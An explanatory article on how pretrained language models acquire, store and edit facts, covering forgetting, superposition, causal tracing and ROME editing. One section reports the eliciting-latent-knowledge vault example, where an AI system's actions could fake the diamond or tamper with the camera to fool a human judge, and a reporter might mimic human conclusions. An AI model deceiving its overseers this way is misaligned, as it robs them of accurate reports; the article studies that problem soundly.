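# Knowledge acquired in pretraining: why it is hard to locate, trace and validate in generalist models

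## What it means to locate, trace and validate what a model knows

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building most current AI models. A neural network learns to predict the next or missing parts of a very large body of data, usually text. Nobody enters facts into the network one at a time, yet a pretrained language model can give the melting point of a semiconductor or the author of a minor novel, and models pretrained on protein sequences or crystal structures learn regularities that their builders never wrote down. Researchers want to find where in the network such knowledge is stored (locating), which training data it came from (tracing), and whether it is true and the model uses it in its answers (validating). Each of these is a research problem for a pretrained network, though they are mostly clerical tasks for a well-kept database.

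### How a pretrained network works

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it, called weights. The largest language models have hundreds of billions of them or more. Software first cuts the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training lowers a quantity called the loss,

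L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}),

where θ stands for all the weights together and x_t is the token that actually comes at position t. If the network gives the right token a probability of 1 percent, that position adds 4.6 to the loss; at 90 percent it adds about 0.1. After each batch of text the training program works out which way to move every weight so as to bring the loss down, moves them all slightly, and goes on to the next batch. So when a sentence about the band gap of gallium arsenide goes by, nothing files it. The weights shift a little, in a direction that makes "1.42" more probable after those words, and the next batch, about football or tax law, shifts the same weights again.

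Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that consist of a stack of similar layers. At each layer the network computes, for each position in the text, a list of some thousands of numbers called the hidden state. A layer changes the hidden state in two steps. Its attention block lets a position draw on earlier positions: it scores how relevant each of them is and adds in a mixture of what they carry, weighted by those scores. Its feed-forward block then works on each position alone, multiplying the hidden state by one large table of weights, damping most of the negative results, and multiplying by a second table. If h is the hidden state that enters the layer, then, leaving out some rescaling,

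a = h + Attention(h and the hidden states before it)

h′ = a + W₂ f(W₁a),

and h′ goes on to the next layer. The entries of the intermediate list f(W₁a) are the network's neurons. From the last hidden state the network computes its probabilities for the next token.

The weights stay fixed once training ends, whereas hidden states exist only while the model processes a particular input. A fact that a model can state whenever asked, without help from the prompt, must therefore be in the weights, and when the model uses it to answer a question, some trace of it passes through the hidden states. Developers do not know in advance which weights hold the fact or what form the trace takes. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of research on how neural networks work, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out that developers design only the training process and in almost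 all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

A model trained for a single task is easier to validate than a generalist model, which serves many tasks. For example, a network that predicts a crystal's band gap from its structure is trained on a table of crystals and their gaps, and its output is always a number in electronvolts. Its makers can set some rows aside and measure its error on them. No such table lists everything a generalist model should have learned. A language model, for instance, uses the same weights to answer questions about semiconductors as it does for poems and computer code. Scientific foundation models are also generalists. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes them as attempts to learn general representations from large and varied scientific datasets and then adapt these to several tasks.

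### Two meanings of "latent knowledge"

Latent knowledge is information that a trained model holds and could draw on, whether or not its answers show it. "Knowledge" here does not imply that the information is true, or that the model believes things as people do. Writers use "latent knowledge" in two ways that are easy to confuse.

In the sciences, what a model knows usually means a regularity that it has absorbed from data and that nobody has put into words. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of protein structure. People cannot work out a protein's folded shape by looking at its sequence, but some networks can predict it, which suggests that those networks represent something about proteins that biologists do not yet know. Such a network was built to output coordinates and has no means of stating a law of folding, even if its weights contain one, so nobody supposes that it is deliberately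 withholding the law.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, consider a different situation, in which a model has information that it does not report. In their example, an AI system runs the machinery of a vault that holds a diamond. Its core is a predictor, which takes in the camera feed and a proposed series of actions and outputs the video that the camera would then show. The system searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to a human judge. Some of these actions protect the diamond, but others would swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera, and their video looks just as good. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering, so the system contains information that the person watching the screen lacks.

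An obvious remedy is to train an extra component, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People can supply training answers only for cases they understand, and Christiano and colleagues describe two different reporters that would fit such answers perfectly. A "direct translator" puts the predictor's internal representation of events into human terms, while a "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the video. Both give the same answers wherever the human labels are right, so their loss is identical and training on those labels does not favour the translator. If some of the labels are wrong, the simulator fits the data better because it reproduces the mistakes. Their answers differ when the video fools people, which is when a reporter is needed.

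Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, have since formalised the problem. They call a variable latent if the questioner cannot observe it directly, whether or not the model can. In their example, a weather model and its developers see the same readings of temperature, rainfall and wind. Sunshine influences the readings, but nobody measures it, so the developers cannot reward an answer about sunshine for being correct. They prove that no training strategy that relies only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest model, even if all the feedback is correct. Such training may still happen to produce an honest model, and the theorem does not cover methods that examine the inside of the network.

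Friedl and colleagues also distinguish honesty from truthfulness. A model is honest if it reports what its internal picture of the world contains, so an honest answer will be false if that picture is wrong. Extracting a model's knowledge and checking whether it is correct are therefore separate tasks, and doing one does not accomplish the other.

### One fact and four questions

Gallium arsenide (GaAs) is a semiconductor used in lasers, solar cells and microwave electronics. Electrons in a crystal can only have energies within certain ranges, called bands. The band gap is the energy an electron needs to move from the valence band to the conduction band, where it is free to carry current. Kayali's chapter *GaAs Material Properties*, published by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, lists the gap as 1.42 electronvolts (eV) for the undoped crystal at room temperature. The gap is also direct, which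 means an electron can cross it without changing momentum. When an electron drops back across a direct gap, it emits a photon, which is why GaAs suits lasers and light-emitting diodes.

Of this fact, and of any pretrained model, one can ask:

1. Is it in the model?
2. Where in the network does it sit?
3. Which training documents did it come from?
4. Is it correct, and does the model use it in its answers?

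For at least some models, the answer to the first question is yes. LLMpedia is an online encyclopedia whose articles language models write from their weights alone, without looking anything up. Its article *GaAs*, written by DeepSeek V3.2, gives a direct band gap of 1.424 eV at room temperature. The restriction on looking things up is essential because a chatbot with web search could copy the same sentence from a web page, which would not be evidence about its weights.

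A single good answer can still make a model seem to know a subject better than it does. GPTKB is a database of statements that researchers extracted from one of OpenAI's GPT models by asking it about one subject, then about the things named in its reply, and so on. Its entry *GaAs* correctly gives the band gap as "direct" and "1.42 eV", but it also classes gallium arsenide as a musical composition and a microprocessor, and lists its elements as gallium and poisoning.

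Whether a fact appears to be present in a model depends on how one asks. In *Mining the Mind*, Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) analysed 100 million statements obtained in this way from GPT-4.1, then among the strongest models available. For 100 marriages that the collection recorded for only one spouse, they asked the model about the other. It returned the missing name 9 percent of the time, nothing 13 percent of the time, and a made-up answer in the remaining cases. The model had produced each marriage when asked about one spouse, but usually could not when asked about the other. Asking a model for an inventory of its knowledge is not much use either. ChatGPT's answer was that it would know more men than women, but the extracted statements about gender covered more women than men.

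DeepSeek's sentence doesn't show where the number is stored. The company has published V3.2's weights, but the files contain arrays of numbers and no entry for gallium arsenide. Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that none of the parts engineers already have names for, such as neurons, layers, or the attention heads that work side by side within an attention block, is a natural unit. Single neurons and single heads respond to several unrelated kinds of input, partly, many researchers think, because networks represent more properties than they have dimensions (superposition). Some representations also seem to span more than one layer. Finding the weights responsible for "1.42" would be real progress on the second question but not on the third or fourth, because the weights don't record which documents shaped them and could equally store a false value.

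Matching the digits in a model's answer to those in a document identifies only a possible source. DeepSeek V3.2 wrote 1.424 and GPTKB has 1.42; Kayali has 1.42, and the Ioffe Institute's *GaAs*, an online reference page on the compound, has 1.424. But the Ioffe page also prints 1.42 beside its band diagram, and the number must appear in one form or the other in a great many textbooks, papers and data sheets. Establishing that a document caused the answer means knowing whether the model would have answered differently without that document in its training data. For a fact repeated so widely, removing any single document would probably not have changed the answer, although together the documents are surely responsible for it. Outsiders often cannot even list the possible sources. Ghosh and colleagues had no access to GPT-4.1's training data, and acknowledge that they therefore cannot estimate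 how well the model retains what it was trained on.

The number is correct if it matches the crystal's actual band gap, and here DeepSeek V3.2 does well. But "1.42 eV" alone is not quite a complete fact. Kayali notes that the gap varies with temperature, purity and doping, and an answer that is right for one sample can be wrong for another. Nor does a correct answer here show that everything else a model says is accurate. Ghosh and colleagues checked samples of GPT-4.1's statements and found about 75 percent of them accurate, whereas the model scored 90.2 percent on MMLU, a standard exam-style test of general knowledge. Such tests cover only what somebody thought worth asking, and a model's knowledge extends well beyond that.

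It is harder to show that a model used a particular piece of knowledge than to show that its answer is correct. A model asked what wavelength of light gallium arsenide emits might correctly answer about 870 nanometres. It may have calculated this from the band gap, by dividing 1,240 by the gap in electronvolts. Or it may have repeated "870 nm" because the figure often appeared next to "GaAs" in its training data, without using the stored gap. The text is the same either way. A probe, a small classifier trained on hidden states, might show that the gap was readable inside the network at that moment, but information can be present without the answer depending on it. Settling the question requires changing the stored gap and checking whether the wavelength in the answer changes with it.

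### The same fact in a database

The Materials Project is a public database of material properties, which its team computes from quantum mechanics instead of measuring. Its records can be located, traced to their source and followed through revisions. The *Introduction* to the project's documentation explains that every material has an identifier, and so does every calculation behind it. Different crystal forms of one compound have separate identifiers. For example, mp-8883 is a hexagonal form of gallium arsenide, not the usual cubic one. A calculation's identifier never changes, but the values on a material's main page draw on several calculations and can change as better ones arrive. The project therefore issues dated releases and asks researchers to cite the one they used.

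It can also be badly wrong. In *Incorrect band gaps?*, a thread on a materials science forum, a user reports getting band gaps of 0.189 and 0.194 eV for gallium arsenide, when the measured value is 1.424 eV. The reply explains that the Materials Project's method of calculation is known to underestimate gaps. The project's *Electronic Structure* page puts the typical shortfall at about 40 percent, but these two values are more than 85 percent too low.

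The database lets readers find out why its listed gap for gallium arsenide is inaccurate. The same page explains which type of calculation supplies the listed gap, how to look up the calculation behind a given value, and how to recompute the gap from it. It also warns that in late 2024 the project changed how it extracts gaps from its calculations, which altered the listed values for many materials. The record of sources can itself be faulty. The April 2026 release fixed a bug that had left the field for the origin of each electronic property inconsistently filled in. The project could fix this because the field existed. DeepSeek V3.2 gives a much more accurate gap for gallium arsenide but has no field recording where that value came from.

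A model pretrained on the Materials Project's figures would learn a band gap of roughly 0.19 eV for gallium arsenide. Its answer would be faithful to its source and honest in the sense of Friedl and colleagues, but a laser designer who relied on it would expect light at around 6,500 nanometres instead of 870, which is reason enough to validate what the model knows. Tracing matters because agreement between sources is weak evidence when they are not independent. NIST's *Model for bandgap_JVASP_1174_GaAs*, a benchmark page from the US standards institute, lists values from three large databases, including the Materials Project, that all miss the experimental gap by 1.33 eV. They agree because they share a method. A reader who sees only a model's output cannot tell whether such agreement comes from independent measurements or a shared error.

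King wants every scientific claim an AI system makes to come with a machine-readable record of the evidence and analysis behind it, and believes that a purely neural system cannot guarantee faithful provenance. Even a perfect record of sources would not remove the need to look inside the network. Someone who wants to correct a wrong band gap without retraining the whole model has to know which weights to change. If a model has learned a regularity that nobody has yet stated, no handbook value exists to compare it with, and examining the network is one of the few ways to find out what the regularity is.

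## How facts enter the weights and why they end up spread out

A language model usually needs many exposures to a fact during training before it can state it. Each exposure makes the right words slightly more probable, but much of that gain fades as the model trains on other text. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, were among the first to follow this process step by step. They continued the pretraining of partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model whose developers publish its training data and intermediate stages. Every 100 steps, they inserted passages about fictional things, such as the fortieth government of Mars. After each step, they measured the probability the model assigned to the closing words of test sentences. Some of these sentences came straight from a passage, some reworded it, and others required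 the model to combine several of its statements.

### One exposure at a time

The probability jumped within a few steps of each exposure and then fell. Copied sentences gained the most, reworded ones less, and those that combined several statements the least. The decline slowed with time, with each doubling of the number of steps since the last exposure erasing roughly the same share of the gain. Some improvement remained about a thousand steps after the last of ten exposures.

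If a fact appears so rarely that the model loses everything it gained from one exposure before the next, the gains never add up, however long training lasts. Chang and colleagues call the longest interval that still allows learning the learnability threshold, though they estimated it by extrapolating the decay curve rather than observing it directly. They also found that a model with 7 billion parameters gained more from each exposure than one with 1 billion, but that a given model gained no more late in training than early on. On this account, more data helps because more facts appear often enough to be learned, not because the model learns more from each exposure as training goes on.

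The wording of repeated passages also affects what a model learns. Ten identical copies of a passage produced larger gains than ten rewordings, but the model also forgot them faster, and the two ended up about level. Wording has a larger effect on whether the model can retrieve a fact. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) report that a model that has seen each biography of an invented person in only one wording can reproduce it word for word but answer almost no questions about it. When the wording varies, only the link between the person and a fact such as their birthday stays the same, so the model gains most by learning that link.

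A model can learn to recognise a fact before it can recall it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models 150 invented facts, each worded ten ways, for instance that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The models learned to tell the true statement from a false one before they could supply the answer themselves. The training loss did not show when either ability appeared. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 showed the same order on real data. They did best on heavily reported figures such as share prices, while their recall of winning lottery numbers never fully caught up with their recognition. Whether a fact appears to be in a model can therefore depend on whether the test measures recognition or recall.

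The loss is also a poor guide to what a model knows in later training. Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026), in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, continued the pretraining of three finished models on about 9,000 updated Wikipedia pages. The loss fell steadily while the models repeatedly learned and forgot facts about people and places. When the smallest model was trained for 100 passes over a reduced set of pages, its recall peaked between the third and fifth passes and then collapsed. They trained only small added matrices, not the original weights, so the instability may be worse than in ordinary pretraining.

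### Common and rare facts

If gains accumulate only when exposures come close enough together, models should do better on facts that appear in many documents. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) had already shown this in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. For each trivia question, they counted the training documents that mention both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about the poet's birthplace. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, correctly answered 25 percent of questions with about 10 such documents and more than 55 percent of those with about 10,000.

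The count of relevant documents is crude. When Kandpal and colleagues read 300 of the documents, only a third contained enough to answer the question. But people who could see the source text did best on the questions about rare facts, and retraining a smaller model without the relevant documents lowered its accuracy, so those questions were not simply harder. They estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion weights to do well on rare facts.

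Factual recall still depends on size in models newer than BLOOM. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 open models, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion weights, on 1,400 questions ranging from the famous to the very obscure. Accuracy rose roughly in line with the logarithm of size. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, although small models have been catching up quickly on tests of reasoning. Some of this regularity comes from the choice of questions, because Li dropped any that a stronger reference model missed and a weaker one got right. Still, a model cannot work out a founding year from general principles, so it can only guess if it has not stored the year.

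### How many facts fit

Researchers measure storage in bits, where one bit settles one yes-or-no choice. In Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, each person has a pronoun, a birth date, a birth city, a university, a subject of study and an employer, all drawn at random from fixed lists. Picking one of 263 employers takes about 8 bits, and the whole set takes

log₂(2 × 67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263) ≈ 47.6 bits.

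Allen-Zhu and Li used a model's loss on the names and these details alone to calculate how many bits it must be storing. They found about 2 bits per parameter (weight) when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times.

If the ratio of two bits per weight holds for a model with 7 billion weights, the model could store 14 billion bits. At 47.6 bits per person, that is enough for about 294 million people, not counting their names. With 100 presentations of each biography in training, the number halves to 147 million. Useless text in the training data lowers it much further. When only one token in eight belonged to a biography, capacity at 100 presentations dropped twentyfold, which would leave about 7 million people. Putting a marker before the useful text, much as a web page carries its domain name, reduced that loss to a factor of two. Allen-Zhu and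 Li believe that 14 billion bits exceeds the content of the English Wikipedia and textbooks combined, so when a large model lacks an obscure fact, too few appearances in training are a more likely cause than a lack of capacity.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) found a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained small models on strings of random tokens and calculated how many fewer bits were needed to encode the strings using the model. Random strings contain no pattern to learn, so every bit saved must come from memorization. Storing the weights as 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

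Part of the gap between 2 and 3.6 bits presumably comes from what each team counted. A model that learns biographies also uses weights to learn the English sentences around the facts, which weren't counted, whereas every token of a random string was. This can't explain the whole gap, because Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, trained models on bare triples such as "Paris, capital of, France" and still found only 2.04 to 2.19 bits on their larger datasets. They required perfect recall of every fact, while Morris and colleagues also counted partial memorisation.

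The figure also depends on which weights are counted. In Basareh and colleagues' largest test, 99 percent of the weights were in the table that holds one row for each token, and leaving that table out would give a far higher figure. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeats the random-data approach with another family of small transformers and gets only about 0.8 bits per weight. Two bits per weight is a reasonable working figure for facts, but not a universal one.

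By any of these estimates, a single weight holds very little. Li puts a founding year at about 9 bits, so even a fact that small needs the capacity of several weights. Those weights don't have to be in any particular kind of block. When Allen-Zhu and Li removed all the feed-forward blocks from their models, the remaining attention blocks stored about as many bits per parameter as the full models did, after 1,000 presentations of each fact.

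### Three features in two dimensions

A feature is a component of the hidden state that appears to stand for one recognisable property. Superposition, in which features outnumber dimensions, has a cost, which a case small enough to draw on paper makes plain. Let three features, namely that a text concerns semiconductors, football or tax law, share a hidden state of two numbers. Two directions in a plane can be at right angles to each other, but there is no room for a third. An even spacing puts them 120 degrees apart:

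s = (1, 0), f = (−½, √3/2), t = (−½, −√3/2).

If the features are present with strengths x_s, x_f and x_t, the hidden state is

h = x_s s + x_f f + x_t t.

To read the semiconductor feature, the network multiplies h and s entry by entry and adds up the results:

h · s = x_s − ½x_f − ½x_t.

A text purely about football, with x_f = 1, therefore gives a semiconductor reading of −½ instead of 0. The network can tolerate this error because its feed-forward blocks damp most negative values. But if a text is about both semiconductors and football, each reading is ½ instead of 1, and if all three features are present at full strength, they cancel to give a hidden state of (0, 0). Superposition works well only when overlapping features rarely occur together.

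Real hidden states have thousands of dimensions, which makes the trade-off much better. Basareh and colleagues cite the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, according to which the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Each overlap between directions can then be slight, but there are a great many overlaps.

The same overlaps affect learning. Suppose a table of weights W turns a list of numbers k, which stands for the subject of a fact, into an output Wk. If the model gets fact b wrong, a training step changes the table by

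ΔW = −η δ_b k_bᵀ,

where δ_b records which way the output was wrong and η is the size of the step. Each entry of the table changes by the product of one entry of δ_b and one entry of k_b. Hardly any of these are exactly zero, so a single fact shifts almost the whole table. The output for another fact, a, then moves by

ΔW k_a = −η (k_b · k_a) δ_b.

*When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye et al., 2026) uses a version of this equation to explain why models forget. If k_a and k_b are two of the directions in the plane above, k_b · k_a is −½, so training on *b* moves the output for *a* half as far as the output for *b*, in the opposite direction. The output for *a* stays the same only if k_a and k_b are perpendicular. This is why no weight corresponds to one fact. Each weight is the sum of small contributions from all the training text.

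The connections that support factual recall also change as training continues. Mousavi and colleagues identified these connections in their smallest model and found that one more pass over the new pages replaced most of them.

### Facts that disturb, help or hide one another

The equation predicts that similar subjects should interfere with each other most. Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?* by giving everyday concepts invented names, so that the models had to learn them afresh. They trained the models on each concept together with the 100 concepts most similar to it, 100 moderately similar ones, or the 100 least similar. GPT-2 Large, an older model with 0.7 billion weights, assigned the right answer an average probability of 57.5 percent when concepts were trained with the most similar ones and 75.9 percent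 when they were trained with the least similar. The same pattern appeared in three newer models, and it persisted when the concepts' descriptions had no words in common.

Overlap can also help. A model that had first learned which concepts are kinds of which others scored 63.74 percent higher on synonyms and antonyms than one that had first trained on biographies. The score is the raw number from which the network computes a token's probability. Learning what things are like and what they can do also helped a good deal with learning their categories afterwards, but the reverse order helped much less.

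Interference gets worse when a model has little spare capacity. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained small models on English and then on Spanish. During the Spanish training, they penalized any change in a model's predictions on text it had generated beforehand. A model that had been trained on 20 tokens per weight could improve its Spanish without damaging its English, but one trained on 17,000 tokens per weight could improve in one language only by getting worse in the other.

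When a model stops giving an old answer, the old fact may still be in its weights. Davidson and colleagues rewrote the training sentences for some of their invented facts so that the answer changed. The models soon gave the new answer when asked, but they still confirmed both the old and new answers as true when shown them.

Palit and colleagues trained a small transformer on two groups of invented people, with each group's hometowns, employers and other details drawn from its own lists. They then trained it on new people whose details all came from the second group's lists. Recall of the first group collapsed before the model had learned much about the new people. It then partly recovered, although the first group never appeared in training again, and after that it slowly declined for good.

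In their explanation, questions about hometowns are so alike that the lists k that stand for them have a large part in common. The new answers all come from the same lists, so the errors also push in a common direction, and the hidden states for the old facts shift together towards the new answers. The differences between old facts survive, but the shift hides them. Once the model has learned the new people individually, the shift interferes with the new answers too, because the network rescales its hidden states to a fixed size and the shift takes up too much of it. Training then removes the shift. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shift from the model's output scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained, which is the actual loss.

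When OLMo 2 1B, a language model pretrained on ordinary text, was trained further on invented people, its older facts collapsed and recovered in the same way. When it was trained on real products and their manufacturers, the older facts did not recover by themselves, probably because the kind of product hints at the kind of manufacturer, so the shift stays useful. Removing the largest single component from the change in each table of weights restored most of the older facts but lost some of the new ones, while removing a random component of the same size did nothing. This is one fairly small model, and larger ones may behave differently.

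No fact corresponds to a single training step or a single weight. The first training step that includes a fact seldom makes it retrievable, and a later step on something else can hide it. In Palit and colleagues' experiments, training on other people's biographies made the old facts retrievable again.

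## Locating a fact inside the network

Learning any fact makes small changes throughout a network's weights, but some parts of the network may matter far more than others when the model recalls that fact. Researchers look for those parts by interfering with the model as it runs and seeing how its answer changes. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced one method for finding them and another for rewriting them, and most later work either builds on these methods or disputes them.

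### Causal tracing

Causal tracing runs a model three times on one sentence, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the sentence normally, and the researchers record the hidden state at every position and layer.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that stand for "Space Needle" before the first layer. The model can no longer tell which building the sentence is about and usually gets the city wrong.
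3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but overwrite a single hidden state with its clean version, and let the later layers continue from there.

The indirect effect of that hidden state is the probability it wins back:

IE = P_restored(Seattle) − P_corrupted(Seattle).

Meng and colleagues averaged the results of this test over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the hidden state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring hidden states in the last layers at the end of the sentence also had large effects, as expected, because the model is about to answer there.

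They then restored the output of each kind of block separately. At the last token of the name, restoring the feed-forward blocks recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring the attention blocks recovered only 1.6. When they froze the feed-forward blocks at their corrupted values, restoring a hidden state in the lowest layers no longer helped. They inferred from this that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers supply what the model has memorised about a subject as soon as its name is complete, and that attention later copies it to the end of the sentence.

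A peak in such a trace can look sharper than it is. Researchers usually restore several neighbouring layers at once because one block contributes so little. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, traced facts in LLaDA, a model that fills in hidden words in any order instead of writing from left to right. When they restored ten layers at a time, they saw a second peak in the later layers. The peak disappeared when they restored one layer at a time, and no single feed-forward block accounted for more than about 3 percent of the lost probability. The first nine layers together recovered 94 percent of it.

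The layer that tracing identifies can also change with the wording. In *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-2 XL three sentences that mention the Eiffel Tower and then call for "Paris". Tracing pointed to a different layer for each: 16, 12 and 20. These are single cases, but a fact stored in one fixed place should be traced to the same layer each time.

### Feed-forward blocks as memories

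Meng and colleagues had a reason to expect facts in the feed-forward blocks. The output of such a block, W₂ f(W₁a), is a sum with one term per neuron:

W₂ f(W₁a) = Σᵢ f(kᵢ · a) vᵢ,

where kᵢ is a row of the first table and vᵢ a column of the second. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed reading this as a lookup. Each key kᵢ matches some pattern in the text, and the better the match, the more of the value vᵢ the block adds to the hidden state. The value, on this account, favours the tokens that usually follow the pattern.

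Meng and colleagues treat the whole list of neuron activations, k = f(W₁a), as one key, and the second table, W₂, as a memory that maps this key to a value, W₂k = v. The pattern across all the neurons then represents the Space Needle, so no single neuron has to. If this is right, someone who knows the key can change the fact by changing the table, as their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), does.

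To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first computes the key k\* by running short random texts that end in "Space Needle" and averaging the activations at the last token. It then searches for a value v\* that would make the model continue with "Paris" if the block produced it, while leaving the model's idea of what kind of thing the Space Needle is as it was. Finally it changes the table W (short for W₂) so that k\* gives exactly v\* and other keys give nearly what they gave before:

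Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, records which directions keys commonly take, so that the edit can avoid busy ones. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives v\*, as required. For any other key k_a, the output shifts by

(v\* − Wk\*) × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k_a) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

An edit therefore disturbs facts with overlapping keys, just as an ordinary training step does.

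On a standard set of editing questions, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8 percent of the time after a ROME edit. Meng and colleagues took this as support for their account of where the network stores facts.

### Does tracing find the layer to edit?

If tracing showed where a fact is stored, edits should work best where the trace is strongest. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this fact by fact in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, had learned. Tracing placed many of them in layers 1–3 or 16–20, but the editing method ROME could change them with edits somewhere between layers 4 and 9. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice, edits worked slightly worse on facts with a stronger trace there (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the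 variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8 percent.

Hase and colleagues also tried erasing and strengthening facts, and got much the same result. Tracing best predicted edit success when they edited the model to produce the right answer from the noisy input that tracing uses, but even then it explained only about 3 percent of the variation beyond what the choice of layer explained.

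These percentages need careful reading, because ROME's average score was above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation among the other layers for tracing to explain. But if an edit works at almost any layer, its success at one layer is poor evidence that the fact was stored there. Hase and colleagues suggest that a network builds up its answer gradually, and that a strong enough change at one layer can override what the others contribute.

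Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, took this point further by studying attention heads. Earlier work had used probes to pick 16 of a model's 1,024 heads as the location of truthfulness, and adjusting those heads made the model's answers more truthful. Wang and Veitch searched for the best adjustment to each set of heads they tested. Random sets of 16 often worked as well as the chosen set, and 5 of the 24 heads they tested individually each matched it on their own. A single fact might be less widely spread than a general tendency like truthfulness, but the same caution applies to any claim about location that rests only on a successful edit.

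Tracing did correctly single out the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works better than at other tokens. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found the same in LLaDA and another diffusion model, although these models process the whole sentence at once and could in principle look up a subject at any token. The best layers for editing only partly overlapped with the traced ones, so Park and Jo chose layers by trying them out.

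### Storage, transport and readout

Part of the dispute comes from using "where the fact is" for several things. Recalling a fact takes at least three steps, and each can happen in a different place:

- Storage: weights turn the subject's name into a hidden state that contains its properties, such as the Space Needle's city.
- Transport: attention carries the relevant property to the position where the model will answer.
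- Readout: later layers turn that property into a high probability for the word "Seattle".

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) separated the first two by experiment. When attention extracted the right property from a subject's hidden state, that property was on average only about 1,000th in the hidden state's ranking of tokens, so attention must select it rather than just pass along the highest-ranked tokens. Replacing the subject's hidden state with one from an earlier layer cut successful extractions by up to half, because attention cannot select a property that the hidden state does not yet contain.

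Causal tracing identifies which hidden states carry information that the answer depends on, but the weights of an earlier layer may have supplied that information. An editing test identifies where a change can alter the answer, which may be at any of the three steps. Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing measure different things.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that locating a fact does help with editing it, provided one finds where it is stored. They edited facts about which sports athletes play in three models of 7 to 9 billion weights. Using probes, they found the layers at which an athlete's sport first becomes readable, and retrained only the feed-forward blocks there to give certain athletes a new sport. For comparison, they retrained the parts that causal tracing picks out. When they switched to multiple-choice questions, the models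 edited at the layers found with probes chose the new sport over 40 percentage points more often than those edited using causal tracing.

They then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Up to 63 percent of the supposedly overwritten knowledge came back after edits at the traced parts, against about 20 percent after edits at the lookup layers. Probes could still read nearly all the old sports from the early layers of the models with traced edits. Those edits had mostly changed how the models retrieved the stored fact and left the fact itself in place. The lookup layers are easy to find with a probe here because there are only three sports. For facts with more varied answers, the team had to find these layers by a more laborious method, and editing them still had an advantage on multiple-choice questions.

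Models without feed-forward blocks stored biographies about as well as models with them, so storage is not confined to those blocks, even though editing methods nearly always target them. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) gives a practical reason for targeting them: attention's output at each position mixes information from other positions, so a fact inserted into attention cannot be kept local.

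### Why edits fail

Newer editing methods follow the same plan as ROME. MEMIT, for example, spreads an edit over several layers and can insert many facts at once. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six methods to correct questions that a model had answered wrongly. Earlier tests had put success at around 96 percent, but under ordinary conditions it averaged 38.5 percent. Much of the difference arose because the earlier tests supplied the correct preceding words of the answer at every step and cut the output off at the right length, which hid any later errors. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) describes one such error, in which the model gives the new answer and then returns to the old one a few words later, so the old fact must still be available somewhere.

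Edits also often fail when a question is reworded. The editor in *ALOE* (Li, Xu and Xu, 2026) shows why, because each edit has a gate that opens when the hidden state matches a learned address. The gate's average opening was 0.860 for the original requests and 0.057 for rewordings, so most rewordings never reached the new fact. Pretraining on varied text lets a model recall a fact from many phrasings, whereas an edit often ties the new answer to only a few.

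Editing a fact can also change how the network arrives at its answer. Benz and colleagues asked GPT-2 XL where Elon Musk was born. Before any edit, words related to South Africa first appeared among the top candidates at layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17, "Germany" was already the top candidate at layer 24. In this one example, the edit seems to have promoted a new answer at an earlier layer instead of replacing the stored birthplace.

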